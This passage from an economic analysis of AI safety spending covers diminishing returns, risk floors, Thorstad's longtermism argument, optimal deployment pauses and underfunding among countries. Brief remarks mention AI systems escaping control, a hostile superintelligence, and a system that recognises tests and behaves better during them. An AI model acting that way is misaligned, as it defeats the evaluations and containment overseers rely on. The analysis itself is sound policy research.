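The estimate better supports the weaker claim that returns diminish at some level of spending. If returns were constant until society had given up all its consumption and removed all the risk, 0.064 percent of consumption would buy only 0.064 percent of the possible risk reduction. The estimated cut is about 85 times as large, and returns that high cannot continue, because nobody can remove more than 100 percent of a risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that this argument works even if the estimate is wrong by three orders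 of magnitude, but by their own figures it fails if the estimate is more than about 85 times too high.

### High early returns and fast saturation

The first dollars spent on safety may be extremely effective even if a moderate budget soon exhausts the good opportunities. Suppose that spending can reach only a fraction φ of the risk, as in Jones's function, so the share of risk left is

(1 − φ) + φ·e^(−ks).

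Every row of the next table matches Shulman and Thornley's estimate for the first 0.064 percent. The rows differ in how much of the risk spending could ever remove. The best budgets are calculated for a 1 percent risk over ten years and a life worth 116 years of income, as in the previous section's rule.

| Share of risk within reach | Risk removed by 1% of income | Best budget, share of income | Risk removed by best budget |
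|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58% | 2.7% | 90% |
| 30% | 29% | 0.8% | 27% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% | 9% |

The best budget in the top row is about 12 times that in the bottom row, although the early evidence would look the same in both. This uncertainty may not matter yet for AI safety, where US spending is below 0.01 percent of GDP. If the early returns are anywhere near this high, even the best budget in the bottom row is more than 20 times current spending. But Shulman and Thornley's estimate comes mainly from pandemic defences, and early returns in AI safety could be much lower.

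As in Jones's results, more effective spending can either raise or lower the best budget. If spending can affect the whole risk, the best budget is zero when k is below about 8.6. It rises to 4.3 percent of income when k is 23, then falls to 2.7 percent when k is 87 and 0.8 percent when k is 490.

### Returns within a year and returns over time

Some safety measures, such as wastewater monitoring, work only while somebody pays for them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model treats all safety effort this way. But research produces knowledge that can protect people for many years. Shulman and Thornley's list includes better protective equipment and prototype vaccines, which could still be useful after the decade in which society pays for them. The calibration of β leaves out that later benefit.

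Returns to safety research can diminish in two ways. Adding researchers in a given year may produce few extra results, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for earlier experiments to finish. Each year's discoveries may also add less protection than those of the year before, if researchers make the easy ones first.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes strongly diminishing returns within any one month. In the model, an AI company normally spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research. At that level, half of what it learns about safety comes from studying the systems it already runs, which takes no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the share spent on safety research, so doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Quadrupling it makes learning 1.5 times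 as fast, and using all the company's computing power makes it 2.7 times as fast.

Returns to additional time, however, stay high in Gan's model. Each month of research at the normal share removes 8.3 percent of the remaining later hazard, which leaves 36 percent of the original after a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same model, gives the same figure. Two years at the normal share remove 87 percent of later hazard, while one year at double the share removes only 71 percent. The section "When waiting buys safety" discusses whether the extra year is worth its own danger.

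Over long periods, research reduces the hazard far more slowly in Aschenbrenner's earlier model than in Gan's. In a version of Aschenbrenner's model from an earlier section, the hazard falls in proportion to t^(−0.3) if the number of safety researchers stays constant. The tenth year of research then removes about 3 percent of the remaining hazard. In Gan's model, the tenth year removes 64 percent, the same as the first.

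### Evidence on AI safety research

The evidence for settling this disagreement is very weak. The figure of 8.3 percent a month in Gan's model comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and not from a measurement. The group judges that the most dangerous period of AI development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and that a system of safety checks would cut this to about 40 percent. Gan treats the checks as a 12-month pause for safety research and works out how productive the research would have to be to reduce the risk by that much.

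The answer is only as reliable as those judgements. If the pause lowered the risk to 60 percent instead of 40 percent, the same calculation would give 3.6 percent a month. The square-root returns to computing power are also an assumption, chosen for illustration. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the same assumptions, so its match with Gan's figures is not independent evidence. Jones's elasticity of 0.01 and Shulman and Thornley's 0.1-point reduction are also judgements.

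Spending data show how much effort goes into safety, but not what it achieves. Charitable funding for AI safety has grown enormously since 2017, but nobody can estimate the returns without a measure of the risk before and after. Gan cites accounts from Anthropic that safety used about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of 2026. He also cites a 2024 call by leading AI researchers for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If 6 percent is the normal level, raising it to a third would make safety research about 1.7 times as fast under Gan's formula, compared with more than five times as fast under constant returns.

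Returns may also be changing quickly. Dario Amodei argues that today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, estimates based on past research could be too low. But some safety research also makes AI more capable, which can bring dangerous systems closer. Estimates that leave out this effect would then be too high.

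## Risk that spending cannot remove

The best safety budgets in the last section differed about twelvefold, depending on the share of the risk that spending could remove. The rest is the risk floor, the hazard rate that would remain even if society spent all it could on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main hazard function has no such floor.

### Where a floor could come from

Spending may fail to remove a risk because the danger comes from nature, because nobody knows of a defence, or because a defence will not be ready in time.

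Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened people long before modern technology. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate how large this risk could be from how long humans have survived. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 (0.007 percent) a year, the chance of lasting the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, which gives the same one-in-ten chance of surviving the 2 million years that the genus *Homo* has existed. The true risk is therefore likely to be below the bound they cite, but this is less certain than that it is below 1 in 14,000.

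Only a species that has survived can study its own record of survival, so a long record might just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models in which humans develop science through one or more chance events. If extinction rates were high, only species that developed science quickly would live to study their past, and they would find a short record. In the simplest model, correcting for this bias less than doubles the bounds on the extinction rate. The bias is severe only if science almost had to take close to 200,000 years to develop, which they consider implausible. No comparable record exists for engineered viruses or AI.

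Some technological risks may have no known defence. The shared flaw in the last section was an example, since adding safeguards could never bring the chance of failure below 1 percent. A commenter on Harris (2023), *Summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks AI may be another. He expects AI systems to have some chance of escaping control every century for as long as they are much more capable than people. This kind of minimum risk depends on present knowledge, so a new discovery could lower it.

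Research may also be able to remove a risk, but not quickly enough. In Gan's model, the hazard from AI falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Suppose a dangerous system will arrive in six months whatever one company does. At the normal pace of safety research, 60 percent of the original hazard would remain by then. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, about a quarter would remain. The company could not reduce the hazard further in that time, but this limit is temporary, so it adds a finite amount to cumulative risk and leaves permanent survival possible.

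### The unremovable share in Jones's model

The mitigation function in Jones's 2025 paper has a floor, (1 − φ)·δ₀, which is the part of the initial risk that spending cannot remove. In his baseline, the initial risk is 1 percent and the floor is half of that.

The best budget depends on the removable risk, φδ₀, rather than the total risk, because extra spending leaves the rest unchanged. If spending can remove at most a tenth of a 10 percent risk, the best budget is the same as for a 1 percent risk that spending can remove entirely.

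When costs and benefits are measured in the same units and the total risk is 10 percent, the best budget is about 6 percent of GDP if spending can remove a fifth of the risk, 16 percent if it can remove half, and 21 percent if it can remove four fifths. If the total risk is 5 percent, the best budget is zero unless spending can remove at least about a quarter of it. Surveys that collect only estimates of the total probability of catastrophe therefore don't provide enough information to decide how much to spend.

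### How a permanent floor affects survival

The danger in Jones's model occurs only once, whereas a risk that spending cannot remove recurs every year. However small that yearly risk is, the cumulative hazard grows without limit, so the probability of surviving forever is zero.

A long future may still be likely. The table adds a constant floor to the first section's example, in which the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and falls by 0.4 percent a year.

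| Chance of surviving | No floor | Floor of 1 in 870,000 a year | Floor of 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 78% | 78% | 71% |
| 10,000 years | 78% | 77% | 29% |
| 100,000 years | 78% | 69% | 1 in 28,000 |
| 1 million years | 78% | 25% | practically 0 |
| For ever | 78% | 0 | 0 |

With a floor of 0.01 percent a year, the declining part of the hazard adds up to 0.25 over 10,000 years and the floor adds 1.0, so the chance of surviving that long is e^(−1.25), or about 29 percent. The floor is only a tenth of the hazard at the start, but it makes up more than half after about 575 years. With this floor, civilisation has an even chance of lasting 4,400 years.

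The same floor would barely change the choices of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner, because it has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 2 to 2.01 percent. The planner would still drive the avoidable hazard towards zero, but the model's chance of "permanent survival" would become the chance of escaping every avoidable catastrophe.

Nobody knows whether a permanent floor exists. If we consider a floor of 0.01 percent and no floor equally likely, the chance of permanent survival in this example is 39 percent, half of what it would be if we were sure there was no floor.

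### Thorstad's argument

Many philosophers think that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value because the future could be so long. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that a high level of risk undermines this claim. His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, has four premises:

1. Every century of human life has the same value, v.
2. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r.
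3. Nothing of value happens after extinction.
4. Safety work today changes only this century's risk.

He does not discount later centuries for being later, but humanity may not survive to enjoy them. The expected value of the future is

v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r.

If r is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of getting through the century rises by f·r. Getting through it is worth v/r, which counts this century and everything expected after it. Multiplying the two gives a gain of

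f·r × v/r = f·v.

Halving this century's risk r gains half a century whatever r is, because r cancels out. If the risk is 20 percent, halving it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, but survival is worth only 5 centuries. If it is 2 percent, halving it adds 1 point, and survival is worth 50 centuries. Removing this century's risk altogether gains one century.

If safety work removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk instead of a fixed fraction, pessimism about risk makes the work less valuable. Removing one point is worth a twentieth of a century when r is 20 percent and five centuries when r is 0.2 percent.

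A gain of f·v can still be large. If the $400 billion of programmes that Shulman and Thornley propose lowered extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, everyone would gain half a year of life at r = 20 percent. For 8 billion people, that is $100 per year of life. A charity that saves a child's life for $5,000 pays about $80 per year of life if the child lives another 60 years. On these numbers, spending to prevent extinction does about as much good per dollar as giving to the best global health charities, but not astronomically more.

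Thorstad then relaxes the premises. At r = 20 percent, cutting the risk in every century by a tenth gains only five ninths of the value of a century, and a permanent cut of 90 percent gains the value of 45 centuries. The gain is larger if later centuries are more valuable, but mainly when risk is low. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 4.5 times the value of the present century at r = 20 percent and about 50,000 times at r = 0.2 percent.

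The conclusion fails if value grows exponentially. At a risk of r = 20 percent per century, the expected value of the future is infinite if each century is at least 25 percent more valuable than the last, which requires growth of only 0.22 percent a year. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. In the growth models with γ above 1, each person's utility has a ceiling, so the value of a century can grow without limit only if population does.

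### Why astronomical value needs a time of perils

The premise that does most of the work is that later centuries are as dangerous as this one. Suppose instead that the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and q in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains

f·v·[1 − (1−r)^N] + f·r·(1−r)^(N−1)·v(1−q)/q.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which never exceeds f·v. The second term is the extra chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by the value of that period, and it can be very large if q is very small. *High risk, low reward* tabulates the gain, in centuries of human life, from cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth.

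| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

(One sentence in the draft gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but its formula gives 16.)

The risk that remains after the dangerous period is a floor that spending cannot remove. A floor of 0.01 percent a year is about 1 percent a century, which limits the gain from safety work to a few centuries at most. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and only natural risk remains afterward, at 1 in 870,000 a year, the gain is about 140 centuries. Safety work therefore has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the floor is very low.

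### Whether the danger will pass

Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. Greater unity among nations would help, because each country now bears only part of the loss from extinction. But even if a country with 5 percent of the world's people cared about everyone, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to act as it does now.

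In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, with the simulation's parameters, a planner who already pays for safety and begins to value the future 20 times as much cuts the hazard about 11-fold. That would reduce a risk of 20 percent a century to about 2 percent, which is still too high for astronomical value in Thorstad's model.

Settling other planets is another proposed way to end the dangerous period. It would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates this century's risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence or a deliberately spread virus. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia, and by then the dangerous period would have lasted too long.

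His paper leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger by managing every other risk. One commenter on Harris's post calls this the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another calls it wishful thinking to expect AI to keep all risk near zero forever, and notes that permanently halving a risk of 20 percent per century would raise the value of the future only from four centuries to nine.

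Wei Dai, another commenter, questions whether high risk could last. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly all the technology it can, no new inventions will surprise it, and it can build defences against every known danger. A lasting risk of 10 percent a century would then require a threat with no affordable defence. He suggests vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached, and puts the chance that any such threat exists at perhaps 20 percent. The number is a guess, but his argument for falling risk doesn't depend on people becoming wiser.

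The hypothesis also need not be likely to matter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 percent a century after two centuries, and that otherwise it stays at 20 percent for ever. The average gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 160 ≈ 16 centuries.

The average gain is less than one century only if the chance of such a fall is below about 0.6 percent. Thorstad's objections show that the case for a time of perils is weak, but they don't come close to showing that its probability is that low. The remaining question is how likely the later risk is to be as low as 0.01 percent a century, since the gain is only a tenth as large at 0.1 percent.

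*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about a constant hazard. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's figure of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. The expected length of the future is 1,000 years at 0.1 percent and 10,000 years at 0.01 percent. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as with a known hazard of 0.018 percent. That hazard is much closer to 0.01 percent than to 0.1 percent because most of the expected future lies in the safer case.

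### His criticism of the early growth model

Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has three objections to it.

In the model, the hazard depends on how much people consume, whereas most people who fear extinction worry about technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. Replacing consumption with technology in the formula might change the results, because both sectors of the economy use technology to produce their output.

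He also doubts that moving workers and scientists into safety always makes the world safer. Extra labour cannot stop a large asteroid without new technology for deflecting it. Ord argues against developing that technology now, because people could also use it to steer asteroids towards Earth, and thinks that misuse is the greater danger.

Finally, the model assumes that society chooses the best level of safety, but Thorstad expects countries to leave the cost to one another and governments to neglect the distant future ("When no single planner sets safety spending").

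Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote to their 2024 paper that Thorstad criticises an earlier draft and that their new model is robust to his criticism. They are right about the role of consumption, because the new hazard function includes technology directly and the hazard still rises and then falls.

The reply is weaker on whether safety effort works. In the new model, society can refuse to use a dangerous technology instead of inventing a defence, but the main formula still assumes that risk has no floor. That assumption is wrong if knowing how to make a virus is dangerous even after every legitimate laboratory has stopped using the knowledge. The new model also doesn't answer the objection about real governments, because a planner is still in charge.

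A floor on risk would matter a great deal to someone who does not discount the future. On Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulated path, the chance of catastrophe in the next hundred years is about 14 percent. Cutting that by a tenth would raise the chance of permanent survival by about one percentage point. Without a floor, that gain is worth 1 percent of an endless future, but with a floor of 0.01 percent a year it is worth about one century, because the future after the dangerous period lasts about 100 centuries on average.

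### When only people now alive count

Thorstad accepts that some safety work may be worth paying for because it benefits people alive today, and he says his argument does little to challenge such work. Jones's case for spending relies on such benefits.

Suppose people have 40 years left to live. A separate hazard of 0.01 percent a year that spending cannot remove shortens their expected remaining lives by 0.2 percent, so protecting them from AI is worth almost exactly as much as it would be without that hazard. Even an unremovable risk of 20 percent a century shortens their expected remaining lives by only about 4 percent. With an elasticity of 0.1, that would lower the best budget against a 1 percent risk from AI over ten years from 1.16 to 1.11 percent of GDP.

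The budget falls much more if the floor is part of the AI risk itself. If spending cannot affect half of the 1 percent AI risk, and the elasticity of 0.1 applies only to the other half, the best budget drops to 0.58 percent of GDP. For people now alive, the best budget therefore depends on the share of AI risk that spending can remove, and hardly at all on other dangers.

Much longer lives would change this. In Bostrom's example, AI gives people a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A risk of 20 percent a century that spending cannot remove would cut that to about 340 years. Without discounting, surviving the arrival of AI would then be worth only a quarter as much. At a 3 percent discount rate, its value would fall by about 7 percent, because the planner gives little weight to the later centuries.

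## When waiting buys safety

A society that can choose when to deploy AI might improve its chances of survival by waiting. In Jones's original gamble, the yearly risk is fixed, so waiting doesn't help. In other models, safety research continues during the delay and lowers the risk that people eventually take.

### The waiting condition

Suppose society deploys AI once, at a date of its choosing. Let p be the chance that deployment kills everyone, and let V be the welfare that follows if it goes well. Waiting another year is worthwhile if

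(fall in p) × V > (benefit forgone) + × (1 − p) × V.

The left side is the extra chance of survival times the value at stake. The benefit forgone is what AI would have added during the year, allowing for the chance that it would have killed everyone. The last term covers other dangers that could strike during the year but that a successful AI would have removed.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* leaves out the benefit forgone by waiting. Bostrom explains that, under this assumption, society should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background hazard.

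In one example, Jones's planner has γ = 2 and a 2 percent discount rate, and AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent. The risk is 3 percent, below the 4.9 percent limit from the earlier section. V is about 342 units of welfare, and people today enjoy 6 units a year. Delaying AI by a year loses about 0.46 units, or four weeks of present welfare, because the faster growth starts later. Each percentage point of risk lowers welfare by about 3.4 units. The planner should therefore wait if a year of research would lower the risk by more than 0.14 percentage points. If it would halve the risk, the gain from waiting is about 11 times the loss.

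Research that removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year removes fewer percentage points over time, so the best wait is finite. If that fraction is a tenth, the planner waits 7.7 years and deploys at a risk of 1.3 percent. If the world also faces a 0.1 percent yearly hazard that AI would eliminate, the best wait drops to 2.7 years, and the planner accepts a risk of 2.3 percent.

### Pausing before switching the AI on

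Houlden adds a pause to Jones's other model, in which society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year during the pause and after the AI is switched off. While the AI runs, consumption grows by 30 percent a year and the extinction hazard is 1 percent a year, or less after a pause. Growth without AI reduces the loss from pausing, since people get richer while they wait and the AI has less to add. In some of Houlden's cases, this growth is enough for the planner to reject the AI altogether.

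He first considers a six-month pause that lowers the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He finds that it raises welfare only if utility curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the hazard to 0.9 percent. The largest gain is 3.27 percent of all future welfare, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4 percent or less.

He then lets the planner choose how long to pause. In his original table, pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, he announced that an error had caused his code to stop at local optima, which are better than similar choices but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in additional cases.

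The correction can be large. With γ = 2, a 2 percent discount rate and a hazard that falls by about 10 percent for each year of pausing, solving the model as Houlden describes it gives an optimal pause of about 14 years. By then the yearly hazard is 0.24 percent. Compared with not pausing, society runs the AI for about six years instead of two and a half, but the total extinction risk falls from 2.4 to 1.5 percent and welfare is about 1 percent higher.

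The same calculation slightly favours a six-month pause, even with the smaller cut in the hazard, but Houlden reports a loss at this curvature, so his six-month results deserve some caution too. His model is also weak in assuming that the pause itself makes AI safer. In reality, as he acknowledges, somebody has to do the research, and the model leaves out its cost.

### Counting the people who die in the meantime

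About 170,000 people die every day, and AI might have saved many of them. Bostrom applies the waiting condition to people now alive, assuming they have 40 years left on average without AI and 1,400 years with it. If they don't discount the future, starting a long life later is worse for them only because they might die before it starts.

Suppose the risk from AI is 50 percent and falls by a tenth every year. The first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points of risk, which adds an expected 70 years of life per person. A 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year subtracts only 17.5 years, because AI would have given the person the long life only half the time. Waiting is therefore clearly better at first, and it stops being better after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

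The table shows some of Bostrom's results for how long to wait.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

It usually makes sense to wait longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting adds little safety if progress is very slow, and a short wait captures most of the gain if it is very fast.

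A 3 percent discount rate lengthens many of these waits, because it reduces the value of a long life in the distant future relative to the next few decades, which a launch puts at risk. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from immediate launch to a wait of 29 years. If life after AI is also twice as good as life now, immediate launch is best again.

Old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones, but Bostrom's perspective and that of Jones's planner differ even more. If the risk starts at 3 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the planner in the worked example waits 7.7 years, while Bostrom's calculation favours immediate launch. The planner gains only faster growth from AI, and new births replace the people who die. Bostrom considers people now alive, whose main gain is avoiding their own deaths.

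However, Bostrom's constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant rate must be 2.5 percent a year to give a life expectancy of 40 years. The 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.8 percent of the world's population, though the rate among people now alive will rise as they age. If the death rate starts at 0.8 percent and rises by 3.5 percent a year, life expectancy is still about 40 years. But with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth a year, the best wait becomes about eight years instead of eight months.

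### Learning about harms

Time can also help people find out whether a technology is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman study adoption while society is still learning about possible harms. According to Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), they conclude that gradual adoption may be best when harms are uncertain and adopters do not bear the full cost. Joshua Gans also studies the question in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025).

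The best pace for adopting a technology depends on how people learn whether it is safe. Suppose full use of a technology brings 1 unit of benefit a year, but there is a 10 percent chance that it also does 20 units of damage a year. Using it before anyone knows whether it does this damage loses an average of 1 unit a year. Once people know, they can choose to use it only if it is safe, which gains an average of 0.9 units a year.

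If laboratory research will settle the question within a year anyway, society should wait. If people can learn only from use, they learn nothing by waiting. When a trial at a tenth of full scale would give the answer in a year, society should start small, because the trial involves only 0.1 units of exposure, where 1 unit is a year of full use. If the trial would take ten years and full use would take one, both involve 1 unit in total, but full use gives the answer nine years sooner, so fast adoption is best.

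This argument for speed assumes that society can stop using the technology and recover from the damage. Nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, so people have to learn about the risk from research, tests and smaller accidents.

Bostrom adds tests to a version of his model. The decision-maker starts by thinking that the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, which average 50 percent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. A single pass lowers the average estimate to about 20 percent, and a single failure raises it to about 80 percent. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it fails. This plan helps only if the people in charge would delay a system that failed, and if the system cannot recognise a test and behave better during it.

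Research by Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) suggests that regulators should also let the pace respond to evidence. They found that when nobody knows how people will learn about the dangers, a speed limit that adapts over time offers the strongest protection in the worst case.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for development

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to pace development, arguing that slower progress could give safety work another year or two. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies two promises a regulator could make under such a policy. One is a ceiling on the monthly hazard. The other is a deadline for each stage of AI development, so that a rival does not overtake.

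In Gan's model, the hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

F measures AI capability, from 0 for an AI that can fully automate software engineering to 1 for one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The term h is state risk, which Gan calls state hazard. The term kḞ, k times the speed of progress, is transition risk, which Gan calls step hazard. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both risks.

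How much knowledge a month of research produces is unknown. In the earlier example from the AI Futures Project, each month of research at the normal share of computing power removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. Gan asks how much lower the true figure could be before the two promises conflict.

At full speed, the whole period lasts 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe each month. Without safety research, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the research takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 available. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive, no policy can meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

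This is a minimum, because the company also needs computing power to develop AI. Gan therefore proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. The company does only safety research for a year. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest still goes to safety. This policy works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the example.

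| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out, relative to the example | What the regulator can promise | Loss of AI services over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No policy can guarantee both | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Both, with a year of learning first | 13% |
| 1 | Both, with 7.5 months of learning first | 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the example. Customers get no service until month 30. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, the two thresholds would fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers would lose 43 percent of the services over five years instead of 13 percent.

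Without a deadline, a ceiling on the hazard can cause very long delays. The simplest way for a company to comply is to slow down whenever the hazard reaches the ceiling and move the spare computing power to safety. In the example, this causes a delay of 12 months, or 25 months if research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The ceiling alone is also a weak guarantee of safety. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would produce a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, although the simulated hazard is well below the ceiling most of the time.

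Rules that fix how companies use their computing power delay development by a predictable amount, but their effect on risk is uncertain. If safety research achieves nothing, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower development means more time with dangerous systems. Requiring companies to use older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points.

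A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that step hazard rises in proportion to speed. If it rises faster than that, the faster passage after the pause could increase the chance of catastrophe instead.

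The calculations rely on the AI Futures Project's judgements and on the assumptions that assessors can measure the hazard and that the danger ends once the final system exists. The two thresholds stay the same if the overall risk is much lower, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. Gan's main practical conclusion, that evidence that safety research works would make a strict limit on risk easier to promise, is more robust.

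### Pausing early or late

Gan also derives a waiting condition, for a pause followed by the original development path. A month's pause lowers total risk if

m × A > w.

Here m is the rate at which research reduces later hazard, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current system. At the start, m × A is 0.119 and w is 0.002, so a pause removes about 50 times as much hazard as it adds. From about month 16 at the normal rate of research, a pause raises total risk, because by then the current system is already dangerous and little hazard lies ahead.

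This condition leaves out the benefits of AI, but counting the deaths of existing people would make little difference at the start. Even at Bostrom's high death rate, they would add only about 0.002 to the monthly loss from waiting. An early pause would still be worthwhile if research removed just 0.3 percent of later hazard a month instead of 8.3 percent.

Bostrom prefers a late pause. He expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers can study the actual system they plan to deploy. In his model, this research moves very fast for weeks or months and fast for about another year, until the easy problems run out. The best plan is often to build the system quickly, sometimes faster than society otherwise would, and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

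Gan models this possibility by letting research productivity triple as AI improves. A pause at the very start is still best unless early knowledge also loses much of its value for later systems. If half of that value is lost, the best 12-month pause begins in month 9 and leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. Better timing reduces the risk much less than pausing at all does.

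A more important disagreement is whether people can safely keep a finished system while they study it. Bostrom assumes that the risk from AI comes from deployment, so people who wait face mainly ordinary mortality. Doubling that mortality shortens his best pause only modestly. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the final system is dangerous as soon as it exists, and holding it for one month would carry a risk of roughly 45 percent. A late pause therefore makes sense only if researchers can contain the system they are studying. An early pause does not require this, but it depends more on whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

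## When no single planner sets safety spending

In most of the models so far, one planner chooses for the whole world. In reality, about 200 governments and a handful of AI companies each decide how much to spend on safety. Protection from extinction is a global public good because it benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. An actor with a share m of the world's stake in survival therefore counts only that share of the benefit of its safety spending but pays the full cost.

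### Why separate countries pay too little

Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $10,000 trillion, roughly a century of its income, and has a probability of 1 percent if nobody spends anything on safety. Each $1 trillion of spending halves the risk, whoever pays:

δ(X) = 1% × 2^(−X),

where X is total spending in trillions of dollars. A planner keeps spending until another dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. One of ten equal countries that care only about their own citizens stops much earlier, when another dollar would still save the world ten dollars, because only one of those dollars goes to that country.

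| Equal countries | Total safety spending | Remaining risk | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the planner) | $6.1 trillion | 0.014% | $7.6 trillion |
| 2 | $5.1 trillion | 0.029% | $8.0 trillion |
| 10 | $2.8 trillion | 0.14% | $17 trillion |
| 70 or more | 0 | 1% | $100 trillion |

With this formula, ten countries accept ten times as much risk as the planner. If a 1 percent rise in spending instead always lowered the risk by 0.1 percent, as in an earlier example, ten countries would spend 12 percent of the planner's budget, but the remaining risk would be only 23 percent higher.

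If countries differ in size, the largest may pay for everything. Suppose one country has 40 percent of the stake and six others have 10 percent each. The large country spends until another dollar would save the world $2.50, of which its own share is $1. That dollar would save each small country only 25 cents, so none of them contributes.

The same problem delays the decline in risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The next table extends their simulation to several equal countries, assuming that the hazard depends on the average share of feasible consumption that the countries keep. A country with a tenth of the world economy then gives up no consumption until the hazard reaches ten times the planner's break-even level.

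| Equal countries | Sacrifices begin in | Peak hazard per year | Chance of permanent survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the planner) | 25 years | 0.18% | 65% |
| 2 | 48 years | 0.28% | 49% |
| 10 | 105 years | 0.89% | 10% |

The wealth effect still makes each country willing to pay more for safety, and the hazard eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year however many countries there are. But the fall starts later and from a higher peak, so a civilisation of ten selfish countries would probably not survive.

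### Shulman's objection

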